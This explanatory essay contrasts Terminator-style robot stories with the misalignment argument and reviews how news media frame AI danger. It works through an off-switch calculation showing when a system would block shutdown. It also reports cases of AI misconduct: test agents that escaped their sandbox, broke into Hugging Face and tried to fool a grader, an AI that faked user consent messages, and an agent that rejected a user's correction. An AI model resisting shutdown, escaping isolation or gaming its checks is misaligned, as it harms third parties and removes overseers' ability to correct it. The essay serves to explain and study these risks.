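# Public understanding of AI risk: film robots, the case for misalignment, and the gap between them

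## What robot films say and what the misalignment argument says

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work people once thought needed a human mind, such as recognising a face, translating a letter or writing a program. People worry that AI will lead to lost jobs, fraud, biased decisions and autonomous weapons, among other things. Some researchers also worry about existential risk, the danger that AI could cause human extinction or drastically and permanently damage humanity's prospects. In May 2023 many of the best-known scientists in the field signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Others think this worry is nonsense. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) contrasts Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who argue that intelligent machines could endanger civilisation, with Yann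 LeCun, who puts the chance of such a catastrophe at effectively zero. The three shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for work on the same technology.

Most people know the danger from films that tell a robot-uprising story, in which machines become conscious or hostile and attack people. Researchers describe a different danger, misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that differ from those its makers or users intended. The system doesn't have to hate anyone. Misuse is a separate danger, in which a person uses AI to do harm. If a system helps a thief exactly as asked, it has done what its user intended.

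### The parts of the robot-uprising story

*The Terminator* (1984) is the robot film people usually have in mind. A military AI called Skynet starts a nuclear war to exterminate humanity, a few survivors fight back, and Skynet sends an android back in time to kill their leader's mother. In its popular form, the story is about a machine with a body that becomes conscious, comes to hate humans, wages open war on them and loses.

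In The Terminator, the body is the android played by Arnold Schwarzenegger, which takes up most of the screen time. Skynet, the system that destroys the world, stays offscreen. The awakening gets a line or two, when a resistance fighter explains that the defence computers "got smart". In the 1991 sequel, Skynet becomes self-aware at 2:14 a.m. on 29 August. Both sides fight the war that follows with guns, and Skynet needs a time machine because the humans win.

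Skynet's attack in the Terminator films is horrible, but the scripts don't give hatred or malice as its motive. The journalist Matthew Yglesias quotes the dialogue in *The case for Terminator analogies*, a 2022 piece in his newsletter, Slow Boring. In the first film, Skynet comes to see all people as a threat, "not just the ones on the other side". In the sequel, its operators panic at how fast it is learning and try to pull the plug. It responds by firing missiles at Russia, because the Russian counterstrike will kill its enemies at home.

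The older film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) leaves out even more of the robot-uprising story. Its computer, HAL 9000, runs a spacecraft and has no body apart from the ship, no scene in which it becomes self-aware, and no army. When the crew discuss shutting it down, HAL treats that as a danger to the mission and starts killing them. The film does include a small-scale human victory, in which the one surviving astronaut disconnects HAL.

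Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a standard AI textbook, has spent a decade trying to get people to stop picturing AI risk as a Hollywood humanoid robot that becomes conscious and decides to hate humans. In a *New York Times* article that The Lowdown Blog (2019) excerpted, he wrote that the problem is machines that take in more information and look further ahead than people can while pursuing objectives people gave them, not the robots in films.

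### The misalignment argument

Russell (2014) had made the case more compactly five years earlier in *Of myths and moonshine*, a reply to a sceptical essay on the website Edge. The Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, reprinted much of the reply as a description of its own position. The primary concern, Russell wrote, is "not spooky emergent consciousness" but the ability to make high-quality decisions. Designers give a system a utility function, a rule that scores outcomes, and a high-quality decision is one whose outcomes score well on average. Such a decision can still seem idiotic to anyone who judges it by a different rule. In a companion piece for Edge, Russell distinguished getting better at making decisions from making better decisions.

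He then claimed that the utility function may not match human values, which are very hard to define, and that any sufficiently capable system will prefer to stay in operation and acquire resources, because both help it succeed at its task. Engineers build AI differently now than they did in 2014, so the argument needs a little more detail to apply to present systems. This version has four premises.

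1. Training rewards behaviour that people can measure.
2. The goal a system learns can differ from the goal its makers meant.
3. Very different goals give a capable system the same sub-goals.
4. The more capable a system is, the harder it is for people to correct.

If all four hold for a capable enough system, people could lose control of it, meaning they could no longer correct or stop it.

Few people dispute that training rewards measurable behaviour, since that is how companies train AI. A simple example is an arcade-game program that Russell discussed in Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015). Its makers gave it the goal of raising the score at the top of the screen, but no knowledge of aliens, bullets, left or right. It learned the rest by trial and error. This works in an arcade game because the goal is to get a high score. Nobody has a score for "be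 helpful" or "write secure code", so engineers substitute something they can count, such as a rater's approval or a passing test.

The count can then diverge from the purpose at two points. First, people may write the objective down badly. Russell compares this to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. He also put the point mathematically. If an outcome depends on *n* variables and the objective mentions only *k* of them, a system that optimises the objective will often push the remaining variables to extreme values, and people may care about one of those. For example, a self-driving car told only to reach the airport as soon as possible would drive as fast as it could, whatever the effect on its passengers' comfort or on pedestrians.

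The word "often" matters in that claim. The forum post *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* questions whether the claim is obviously true. Maximising a quantity probably pushes the neglected variables to strange values, but pursuing a target that ordinary values can satisfy might not. For example, a car told to arrive by six doesn't need to speed if the roads are clear.

The problem can also arise in the learning. Even if the objective is good, the system may learn something else from it. In an interview for Aventine, Russell described researchers who tested what image-recognition programs had learned. In many cases, the programs did just as well when shown only a border a few pixels wide and none of the object itself. They had learned which backgrounds go with which objects. Russell said that was perfectly reasonable from the algorithm's point of view.

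This second kind of failure matters more than it did in 2014, when Russell wrote about a utility function that a designer specifies. Nobody specifies one for a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Its makers adjust billions of numbers until the outputs score well, and they can't directly read from those numbers what goal, if any, the system has. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares base their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on this problem. They argue that engineers grow these systems rather than craft them, and that training a system to behave well doesn't settle what it will pursue once it has more options. They compare this to evolution, which selected humans for having surviving offspring but produced a taste for sweetness that people now satisfy with artificial sweetener.

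An image recogniser has no goals, but it shows that a learned rule can differ from the intended rule even when every test score looks good. Applying this to the goals of a system that makes plans is an extrapolation. It is much less speculative in 2026 than it was in 2014, for reasons explained below in the discussion of the Hugging Face incident.

The claim that different goals lead to the same sub-goals is called instrumental convergence. Money is an everyday example, since having some probably helps with whatever a person wants to do. Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom applied the idea to machines. Writing in *Nature* in 2016, Jim Davies retold two of Bostrom's examples, an AI whose only goal is to make paper clips and an AI that calculates the digits of pi. Their goals are unrelated, but both systems end up taking over the world's resources. Staying in operation is another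 shared sub-goal. According to a lecture slide by Russell (2017), "It's just hard to fetch the coffee after you're dead," even though death isn't bad in itself for a robot.

These thought experiments show that if a system plans well and pursues its goal without limit, the sub-goals follow. Whether any actual system meets those conditions has to be determined by examining that system.

The last step in the argument is that capable AI is harder to correct than ordinary software, where somebody notices the fault and writes a patch. People struggle to check plans that they could not have made themselves, and a system with a good model of its surroundings also has a model of the people who might stop it. Once banks and power grids depend on the system, stopping it disrupts them too. The extreme case is superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. Russell, in a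 passage that the Future of Life Institute quotes, says that deploying an optimiser more intelligent than the people who set its objectives is risky because the deployment is unpredictable and potentially irreversible.

Presentations of the argument sometimes omit that a more capable system is also better at understanding what people mean, so it may need less correcting. The premise matters only if a system understands what people meant and pursues something else anyway.

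None of the four premises involves consciousness. Davies points out that viruses are dangerous without it, and even suggests that a conscious AI might be safer, since empathy helps restrain people from immoral acts. He worries that people who define a dangerous AI as a conscious one will think that preventing consciousness prevents the harm. The argument also doesn't require a machine to throw off its programming, because the risk comes from whether its objectives were correct. A program that rewrites itself does so by executing the code it started with, according to *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, a page by MIRI, the research institute where Yudkowsky and Soares work.

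### A worked example: the off switch

People tend to resist the step from "an AI has a job to do" to "it stops people from switching it off", because the second sounds like fear. A small calculation shows how few assumptions this step requires.

Suppose a system scores a finished task as 1 and an unfinished one as 0. There is a 10% chance that someone will switch it off before it finishes. It can block the switch, but doing so lowers its score by 0.01, perhaps because it loses a little time. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected score is 0.9 × 1 = 0.90. If it blocks the switch, its expected score is 1 − 0.01 = 0.99. A system that picks the option with the higher expected score will block the switch, and that choice requires only arithmetic.

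If the chance of a switch-off is *p* and preventing it lowers the system's payoff by *c*, then blocking the switch yields 1 − *c* and leaving it alone yields 1 − *p*. The system does better by blocking whenever *p* is larger than *c*, so making people more reluctant to use the switch doesn't help much. With *p* at 2% and *c* at 1%, the system still blocks the switch, because blocking yields 0.99 and leaving it alone yields 0.98.

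So the result doesn't depend on consciousness, but it does depend on other assumptions about the system. It assumes that the system compares expected outcomes and picks the best one, and that it has information about the switch and can easily block it. It also assumes that the system gives weight only to the task and treats the task as certainly the right one. The table changes these assumptions one at a time, except in the last row, which varies the case in the row above.

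| Change to the example | Leave the switch alone | Block it | System's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.99 | Block |
| Blocking costs 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.85 | Leave alone |
| Blocking carries a penalty of 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.49 | Leave alone |
| A switch-off counts as half a finished task | 0.95 | 0.99 | Block |
| A switch-off counts as much as a finished task | 1.00 | 0.99 | Leave alone |
| One task in ten is harmful (−1), and people switch off exactly those | 0.90 | 0.79 | Leave alone |
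| One task in ten is harmful, and people switch off one in ten at random | 0.72 | 0.79 | Block |

Getting a system to value correction requires precision. Let *r* be the credit it receives when people switch it off. Leaving the switch alone then yields 0.9 + 0.1*r*, which beats the 0.99 from disabling it only if *r* is above 0.9. Too much credit is worse than too little. At *r* = 1.2, the system does best by provoking people into switching it off at once, since that yields 1.2 and working normally yields 1.02. The system behaves well only if *r* is between about 0.9 and 1, and developers have to get it into that range in a system whose values come out of training.

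Russell prefers to make the system unsure of its goal. In his lecture slides on the off-switch problem, he argues that such a robot has an interest in letting people switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues including Russell, works out the mathematics. The table's last two rows show a crude version of the argument. The chance of a switch-off is 10% in both, as before. In the upper row, people reach for the switch when the task is a bad one, so a system that blocks it loses useful information. In the lower row, people press the switch at random, so the system can learn nothing from them and blocking is again the better choice for it. Doubt therefore helps only as long as the system has good reason to think its overseers know something it doesn't. In an essay for BBVA OpenMind, Russell argues for reorienting the whole field around systems with this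 kind of explicit uncertainty. The idea is attractive, but it requires a system that stays uncertain and people whose judgement deserves the deference.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was running cybersecurity tests on AI agents, which are systems that carry out digital tasks on their own. Without authorisation, the agents escaped an environment meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

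OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. CyberScoop, a security news site, reported the company's conclusion that alignment had failed as much as security had. The agents don't seem to have acted out of malice. Fortune (2026) quoted Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who had worked on the company's own technical account and whose main impression was that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) summarises its findings: the agents were looking for ways to get cheated answers past an automated grader, and the attack became part of that research.

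This is good evidence for the half of the argument about measurement and learned goals. Carefully trained systems were given a harmless task with a measurable result, and they pursued that result in a way no one had intended, at a third party's expense. METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from the leading developers acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

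The evidence for the other half is thinner. OpenAI could still stop the agents, so people had not lost control in the sense that matters for extinction. But the agents had been breaking through systems for two months before anyone realised what they were doing, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, so nobody could correct them during that time. The agents showed little sign of self-preservation. Some gave up their own runs for the benefit of the group and called this "sacrificing". This fits poorly with a film robot that clings to life. It is consistent with the off-switch example, where staying in operation matters only as a means to the task, but that consistency is weak evidence for the argument.

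Some features of the episode limit what anyone can infer from it. The agents were being tested on hacking, with reduced safeguards, and that setting encourages hacking. The investigators didn't have time to read the records by hand, so they relied heavily on one of the models that had taken part. METR's chief scientist called that model's analysis "very credulous" about the agents' stated reasons. OpenAI set the terms of the inquiry and limited it to a single week. METR itself wants proper root-cause investigations into what motivated the agents and how training produced those motives.

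Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, was less reserved. She wrote that, compared with the incidents of six months before, this one felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", and that she was not sure there would be another warning before it was too late. Few people who had seen the records have made the argument as bluntly in 2026. Her percentage expresses a feeling about a trend, and the records contain no measurement that would support or refute it.

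### What the critics say

In 2014, Russell was answering *The Myth Of AI*, an essay by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier that deserves attention in its own right. Lanier (2014) imagines that somebody finds a cheap way to print small assassination drones. In one scenario, teenagers or terrorists send them out to kill people. In the other, an AI does. Lanier thinks the difference doesn't matter, because the drones do the killing and society has to deal with them either way. He sees worrying about the algorithm as a way of avoiding the political problem. He also wrote that no algorithm good enough to run the drones existed.

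He is right that a harmful system needs some means of acting on the world, but drones are only one such means. Russell replied that a highly capable decision maker with an internet connection can use billions of screens and most of our infrastructure, and that society can't deal with those by restricting them. The agents of July 2026 used nothing more unusual than other people's computers. On technology that doesn't exist yet, Russell liked to recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic energy less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. The anecdote shows that confident denials can be wrong, but not that the denial discussed here was.

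In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 article for *Scientific American*, LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. Evolution gave that drive to social animals such as humans, but machines didn't go through that evolution, and nobody has to build the drive into them. This answers the robot-uprising story, in which machines hate people, and any version of the misalignment argument that assumes ambition comes with intelligence, but not the off-switch example, which involves no drive to dominate. Russell made this point in a public exchange with LeCun that year, using the example of a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee and a person who might switch it off.

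LeCun replied that nobody sensible would give a powerful machine a single open-ended objective with no safeguards, and that people will find and fix bad objectives as they go, much as they amend laws. In the table, this safeguard is the penalty for blocking the switch, and it works there. But a penalty covers only the acts that the people who wrote it thought of. A system can avoid being switched off without touching the switch, for instance by hiding whatever would make someone use it. Engineers also train language models by rewarding behaviour that looks as if the penalty were there, rather than by writing the penalty in. LeCun's position is therefore stronger for machines that people could build with explicit objectives than for the ones companies sell.

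In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to matter about as much as electricity or the internet and to spread over decades, because institutions are slow to hand over consequential decisions. They argue that this slowness offers protection, since a system has to prove reliable on small tasks long before anyone trusts it with a factory. A system that stole paper clips because it was told to get them quickly would fail that early test. They consider catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk and deception by models an engineering problem for developers. Their main objection is to treating alignment as the only defence, because access limits, monitoring and audits keep many dangerous technologies in check without anyone having to perfect their inner workings.

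In terms of the off-switch example, Narayanan and Kapoor want to raise *c*, the cost of blocking the switch, or remove the option altogether. This is a serious proposal that doesn't depend on solving the problem of learned goals. Critics usually reply that early tests filter out clumsy systems, but a capable one may do well on the errands because it has worked out what the testers look for. The Hugging Face incident lends some support to each side. The agents put great effort into fooling an automated grader, which weakens the case for relying on tests as a filter. But the incident happened before any release of the research model chiefly responsible, OpenAI tightened its security and monitoring afterwards, and better isolation might have prevented the break-in whatever the agents were trying to do. The underlying disagreement is about how many such lessons there will be before an irreversible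 mistake. Field found the same split among AI experts generally, between those who picture AI as a controllable tool and those who picture it as an uncontrollable agent.

### Is it like *The Terminator*?

Journalists often illustrate AI risk with the Terminator, and many people who worry about the risk wish they wouldn't. The journalist Kelsey Piper said on a 2021 podcast that the risk doesn't look much like the film, and that stories in which robots "develop a deep loathing for humanity" had damaged work on the risk. The writer Sam Harris, interviewing Yudkowsky in 2018, called the fear of spontaneously malicious machines a cartoon. Yudkowsky agreed that all sides were by now annoyed with the Terminator pictures.

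skluug, a pseudonymous blogger who claimed "zero relevant expertise", then disputed the critics of the comparison in *AI risk is like Terminator; stop saying it's not* (2022). The essay reduces the case for concern to two claims, that people may eventually create AI more powerful than themselves and that this AI may not share their goals. Both are also the premise of the film. The complaint about hatred fails because Skynet, like HAL, attacks for instrumental reasons. skluug suspects that the critics are thinking of *The Matrix*, in which a machine compares humanity to a plague. Some objections are valid, since time travel is implausible and the war between humans and machines is far too even. But skluug notes that the second flaw makes the real risk "worse than Terminator", so it is a poor reason to reassure people.

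In the post, skluug also accuses people of disowning the film mainly to avoid sounding crazy. They then describe machines that wipe out humanity, which leaves listeners wondering why they disowned it. In one of the post's examples, the journalist Dylan Matthews misread his source while distancing AI risk from the film. His Vox article on why an AI disaster won't look like *The Terminator* drew on scenarios by the researcher Paul Christiano in which AI systems seek influence. Matthews took that to mean persuasion. Christiano replied that he had meant influence of every kind, with control of the military as a central example, and that this scenario "really is more like Terminator".

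Yglesias sided with skluug but also supplied the best argument against them both. He has seen the first two films dozens of times and knows that the relevant part is Skynet. Most people saw them once, years ago, and remember a man in a leather jacket with a shotgun. If that is what the word "Terminator" brings to mind, an accurate reading of the script doesn't matter. Yglesias quotes a BBC article that shows this confusion. It reassures readers partly on the ground that AI is a long way from being able to control a body, which is a fair reply to fears of the android but doesn't address Skynet, which only had to launch missiles.

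The film also leaves out half of the misalignment argument. It includes a version of the common sub-goals, and the scene with the plug is a decent picture of people trying to correct a system too late. But the film doesn't explain how a machine built to defend a country came to pursue something its builders never intended. Yglesias fills this gap by supposing that somebody instructed Skynet to eliminate threats. Training and learned goals are the part of the problem that engineers can work on, but a viewer who knows only the film could easily conclude that the remedy is to blow up the laboratory, as the heroes try to do in the sequel. The effect of a film reference also depends on the audience. One that gets a stranger's attention at a party may well lose an engineer or a civil servant, whose job rewards sounding sober.

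Yglesias would keep the comparison and immediately add that the worry is about Skynet, not androids in the street. Neither he nor skluug had data on whether listeners remember that qualification, though it could be tested.

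## How news and entertainment portray AI danger

Most people see the Terminator in a film or next to a headline, with no explanation that the worry is about Skynet, the AI behind the robot. Film-makers created the image, and editors keep reusing it. Writers now use it both to frighten readers about AI and to tell them to calm down. Over the past decade, researchers have measured the tone of AI news fairly well but have hardly counted the pictures.

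### Where the killer robot comes from

The broadest study of these stories is the Royal Society's 2018 report *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, ran the project with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge. The report writes up discussions from four workshops held between May 2017 and May 2018, which brought together more than 150 people, including AI researchers, literary scholars, journalists and policymakers. It covers the English-speaking West, and mostly Britain. The organisers didn't present it as a systematic review, and most of its claims about which stories dominate rest on the participants' judgement.

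The participants thought that popular stories about AI usually give the machine a human-like body, show a future that is either wonderful or terrible, and come from a narrow range of people. Such stories are far older than computers. In the *Iliad*, the smith god Hephaestus has golden attendants who can think and speak, and another legend credits him with Talos, a bronze giant who throws stones at invaders. Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, the source of the word "robot", is about artificial workers who rebel and destroy their masters.

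AI in film and television often has a human body because filmmakers need something to show, and human actors are available to play the part. People also take humans as their model of intelligence and tend to imagine machines doing human jobs. Novelists have more freedom. E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops* and Iain M. Banks's Culture novels both describe AI that runs a whole society without being a humanoid robot.

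Films cast AI as a villain because a story in which nothing goes wrong is boring, and writers who want an audience look for conflict. Studios then approve films that resemble earlier successes, which is how the Royal Society explains why the Terminator franchise has lasted. At the first workshop, a researcher presented an analysis of more than 100,000 film subtitles, in which control over the machine, or the loss of it, was a recurring theme in films about AI. The films share this theme with the misalignment argument, even if they get the reason for the loss of control wrong.

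Intelligent machines in Japanese fiction usually have bodies too, but they are more often friends or tools. According to the workshop findings, people in Japan most often depict an intelligent machine as Doraemon, a podgy blue robot cat, while people in Britain most often use the T-800 Terminator. The camera's need for a body therefore doesn't explain the hostility. The need for conflict doesn't fully explain it either, since a plot can put the robot on the hero's side.

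Russell objects that the film gives the wrong account of a real long-term danger. Although he spoke at the third workshop, the Royal Society worried mainly that extreme stories, hopeful or frightening, would draw attention away from existing problems such as biased decisions, loss of privacy and unreliable digital infrastructure. It also warned of bad regulation and misdirected research money. It judged that many popular stories dealt with technology "decades if not centuries away". That is harder to say about loss of control now that AI agents have escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face. The Society did see some benefit in frightening stories, as some participants thought fear of nuclear technology had helped the people who worked on it build a focus on safety into their culture.

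The Society thought controlling the stories was neither possible nor desirable. Its recommendations were modest: people who talk about AI should be clear about what is uncertain, invite a wider range of storytellers and hold public dialogues. It also suggested looking for other images of intelligence, such as ant colonies, beehives and companies, where no single body is in charge. Researchers could still open with a familiar film and use its implausibility to introduce a better account, which is close to what Yglesias recommends.

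### How it gets into the news

News stories about AI safety are hard to illustrate because nobody can photograph an AI objective that differs from what the designers meant. The Royal Society described newsrooms that are short of advertising income and compete for attention with familiar, sensational images. Staff under time pressure draw on a small stock of pictures. The Society reported that the Terminator was "the image of choice" for many British outlets when they discussed AI safety.

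In January 2015, for example, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter after gathering about 70 researchers in Puerto Rico. The signatories argued that it was time to study how to make AI robust and beneficial as well as more capable, according to the summary in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015). The letter's boldest sentence was probably "our AI systems must do what we want them to do."

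Colm Gorey covered the open letter for Silicon Republic in *Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking sign deal to keep AI from ending humanity* (2015), which ran under a picture of a Terminator robot. At CNET, Statt (2015) began *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines* with "a sociopathic supercomputer that could enslave mankind", although he put it decades away. IFLScience used a picture caption claiming that leading thinkers wanted to act now "to prevent the creation of terminators". This coverage presented a request for research as a deal to save humanity, and used killer robots from films to represent the possibility that a system won't do what people want.

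Two people behind the letter complained about the coverage in general that same week, in Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015). Viktoriya Krakovna, a founder of the institute, was alarmed that reporters had written almost exclusively about superintelligence. Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell who had contributed to the letter, said the popular press always "goes for this really extreme angle". He was more concerned about people giving systems high-level goals, and wanted to be sure the systems "don't achieve their goals by something dramatically different than you could anticipate". That is a good short statement of the misalignment problem, which the press had left out. Selman offered it as the sober alternative to the scary story.

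The writer of the magazine's corrective then made the opposite mistake. He accused journalists of lying and described the researchers who were extremely concerned about superintelligence as a tiny minority. Soon afterwards Elon Musk announced $10 million for the institute to distribute for research on keeping AI beneficial, and the writer added a note admitting that he had underplayed the institute's interest in the subject. A reader who followed the whole episode could have wrongly concluded either that killer robots were on the way or that nobody serious was worried.

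Headlines can mislead readers even without a picture. In May 2014, Hawking, Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek published a column in *The Independent* about the promise and the risks of AI. The website io9 reported in its headline that Stephen Hawking said AI "Could Be Our 'Worst Mistake In History'". Klee complained in *Stephen Hawking did not just predict the end of civilization* that readers were skipping over the word "could". The headline also named only Hawking, the most famous physicist of the group, and left out Russell, its only AI researcher. In fairness to io9, *The Independent*'s own headline had already tied the column to *Transcendence*, a new film about AI.

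Even when researchers try to correct the film-robot image, their work is often presented with it. Luke Muehlhauser, then the head of MIRI, wrote *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) for the World Economic Forum, and it ran with a photograph of a humanoid robot's hand. Walsh (2015), an article by the AI researcher Toby Walsh, appeared with a painting of the Terminator on a brick wall. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Researcher* introduced an interview with Russell with references to the latest Terminator film and "robot overlords". Gaskell (2019), an article about the Royal Society study on a knowledge-management site, had a header image adapted from *Terminator 3*. Writers seldom choose their own illustrations, which probably accounts for most of these cases.

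In *The Top Myths About Advanced AI*, Tegmark's Future of Life Institute criticizes the pictures used to portray AI danger, typically "an evil-looking robot carrying a weapon". It says one such picture can convey mistaken ideas about consciousness, malice and bodies at once. It adds that researchers who know each other's views only from alarming quotes in the news may think they disagree more than they do.

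### What the counts show

Examples like these don't show how common the film version is. Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, made the first serious attempt to measure how a newspaper treated AI over time. They searched every *New York Times* article from January 1986 to May 2016, more than three million in all, and found more than 8,000 paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". Three paid online workers rated how pessimistic or optimistic each paragraph was about the future of AI and marked which hopes and concerns from a list it expressed.

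Optimistic articles about AI outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the thirty years, and both kinds became more numerous after 2009 as interest in AI grew. But by the end of the period, the share of AI articles that expressed a fear of losing control of AI had more than tripled since the 1980s.

The tripling is only a rough estimate. The workers marked loss of control just 231 times in thirty years of coverage, and because such concerns were rare, Fast and Horvitz counted a paragraph if even one of the three workers had marked it. When they checked that rule on a different concern, military uses of AI, about 19% of the marked paragraphs didn't express it. If the same rate holds for loss of control, the true number is nearer 187, or about six a year. False marks at a steady rate would tend to hide a rise rather than create one, so the upward trend is probably real.

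The definition of the category is a bigger problem for the question of film images. The researchers described loss of control as people losing control of powerful AI, "e.g., Skynet or 'Ex Machina' scenarios". A paragraph about a killer android and a paragraph about scientists debating safety would both count. Their printed example is of the second kind, a 2009 report on computer scientists discussing limits on research. The link between AI articles and the newspaper's "science fiction" keyword was strongest in the early 1990s, which suggests that films weren't driving the growth. However, "doomsday" appears among the typical keywords only in 2010–2015.

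Fast and Horvitz also trained a program on the marked paragraphs and ran it on Reddit posts from 2010 to 2015. Talk of losing control of AI rose there too, so the trend is less likely to be a quirk of one newspaper. We can't tell from this whether the news led the public or followed it.

*Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* (Chuan, Tsai and Cho, 2019) analysed coverage in five American papers from 2009 to 2018. According to *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (2024), the study found that business and technology were the main subjects, and that benefits came up more often than risks, although risks were discussed more specifically. *Landscape* also cites a 2022 analysis by Nguyen and Hekman, which found an increasingly critical tone in *The New York Times*, *The Guardian*, *Wired* and *Gizmodo*. Neither result suggests that the press focused on robot uprisings.

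According to studies published since 2025, the news covers the dangers of AI much more than it used to, but it concentrates on ordinary ones. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) sorted the risks in news coverage from 27 countries. Societal risks received the most coverage, followed by legal and rights-related risks, unsafe content and cognitive risks. Existential risk came fifth, ahead of only environmental risk. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, a related comparison of six countries, found that the order of priorities varied between them. Left-leaning and right-leaning American outlets also stressed different risks and described them in politicised language.

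*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) found that three leading American dailies were cautious in tone and wrote more about AI's everyday uses and present effects than about speculative futures. The tone was more positive when the only people discussing an AI tool were those who made or sold it. Serious newspapers still discuss extinction, though. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes another study of three newspapers, in which comparisons of AI with nuclear weapons or climate change were a common theme. Those comparisons have faults, but unlike the Terminator, they place AI among dangers that governments already deal with. Film material also still appears in the news. Horvathova's 2024 master's dissertation at the London School of Economics examines how science fiction and real-world argument meet in British coverage of existential risk.

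The evidence above covers topics, tone and kinds of risk, but the evidence on pictures is much weaker. An informal tally looked at 16 news stories from 2012 about a new Cambridge research centre on existential risk. Eight had a picture from the Terminator films, eleven mentioned the films in the text, and all but one included the Terminator or HAL. Sixteen stories about one announcement can't represent all AI news, but they support the Royal Society's remark about British editors.

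While running Facebook's AI research, LeCun said he was seeing the Terminator less often in press illustrations for AI stories. He recalled that "it was always Terminator, 100 percent", in an interview quoted in The A.V. Club's *Facebook's AI head wants us to stop worrying about Terminators*. He may well be right, but this is one man's impression. The Royal Society had no proper study of recurrent images in AI news, and asked for one in 2018.

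### The film as a reason not to worry

People can also use the Terminator to dismiss concerns about AI. In a 2015 online question session, reprinted in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015), a teacher told Hawking about "The Terminator Conversation", in which he would tell his students that the media exaggerated the dangers of AI. He said the real danger was software with no motives or evil intent that ruthlessly optimises a function people wrote. Hawking replied that the media did often misrepresent him, and that "the real risk with AI isn't malice but competence". The teacher had rejected the film's scenario and felt reassured, even though the danger he described was the one that worried Hawking.

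Two American columns from September 2026 argue for calm in more detail. Both respond to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from the AI company Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone. A colleague had then put the chance above 10%.

In The Patriot Post's *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2026), the columnist Rich Lowry argues that people who have seen *The Terminator* are unlikely to give an AI control of nuclear weapons. He also can't see how a hostile superintelligence would kill everyone. It would have to act in the physical world, by launching missiles or releasing a virus, and if it has no physical means of doing so, people can presumably unplug or contain it. He treats a criminal who uses AI to design a virus as a separate problem, and accepts that weapons and laboratories will need protection from AI-assisted attacks. He argues that nobody could trust China to keep an agreement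 to slow down, so America might still get "Skynet, only with Chinese characteristics". He adds that stopping research at home would give up the tools needed to defend against other people's AI.

The policy arguments don't depend on the film, and a reader could accept them while thinking the risk is serious. Lowry is also right to distinguish misuse from an AI that acts on its own goals. But his point about nuclear weapons mostly addresses the plot of *The Terminator*. His question about physical means is better. It resembles Lanier's about drones, and Russell's reply about internet access applies to both. Pulling the plug raises the off-switch problem, and Lowry himself mentions in brackets that Skynet attacked because people tried to deactivate it.

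Steven Greenhut takes a different view in *Terminators aren’t coming for us yet, so chill over AI* (2026), first published in the *Orange County Register* and then by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. He concedes quite a lot to people who worry about AI. An AI agent flattered him, turned harsh when he asked it to stop, and rejected his correction about a book he had written. He found this creepy and says it helps him understand the push for new laws.

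He objects that the laws won't work. He expects vague rules to produce lawsuits, slow down useful products and protect big companies from start-ups. He thinks legislators who struggle to modernise the computers at the Department of Motor Vehicles can't impose meaningful controls on systems that even their makers don't understand. His worry about legislators' competence is reasonable, but Yudkowsky and Soares also start from the makers' lack of understanding and conclude that nobody should build more powerful versions.

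Greenhut's column also uses the film both to reassure and to alarm. The headline tells readers to relax because no Terminators are coming yet. Further down, he cites a report by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British group that counted 1,664 real-world "loss of control incidents" in 2026. In one, an AI system inserted fake messages from a user to simulate consent. Greenhut says the report reads like the scene just before Skynet becomes self-aware. His comparison brings in self-awareness, but the faked consent is worrying whether or not the system is self-aware.

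### Coverage of real incidents in 2026

These columns are opinion pieces, so they can't show how reporters covered the incidents of 2026. No one seems to have systematically counted the film images in that coverage yet. The academic studies take a long time to appear, so they almost certainly don't cover the events of last summer.

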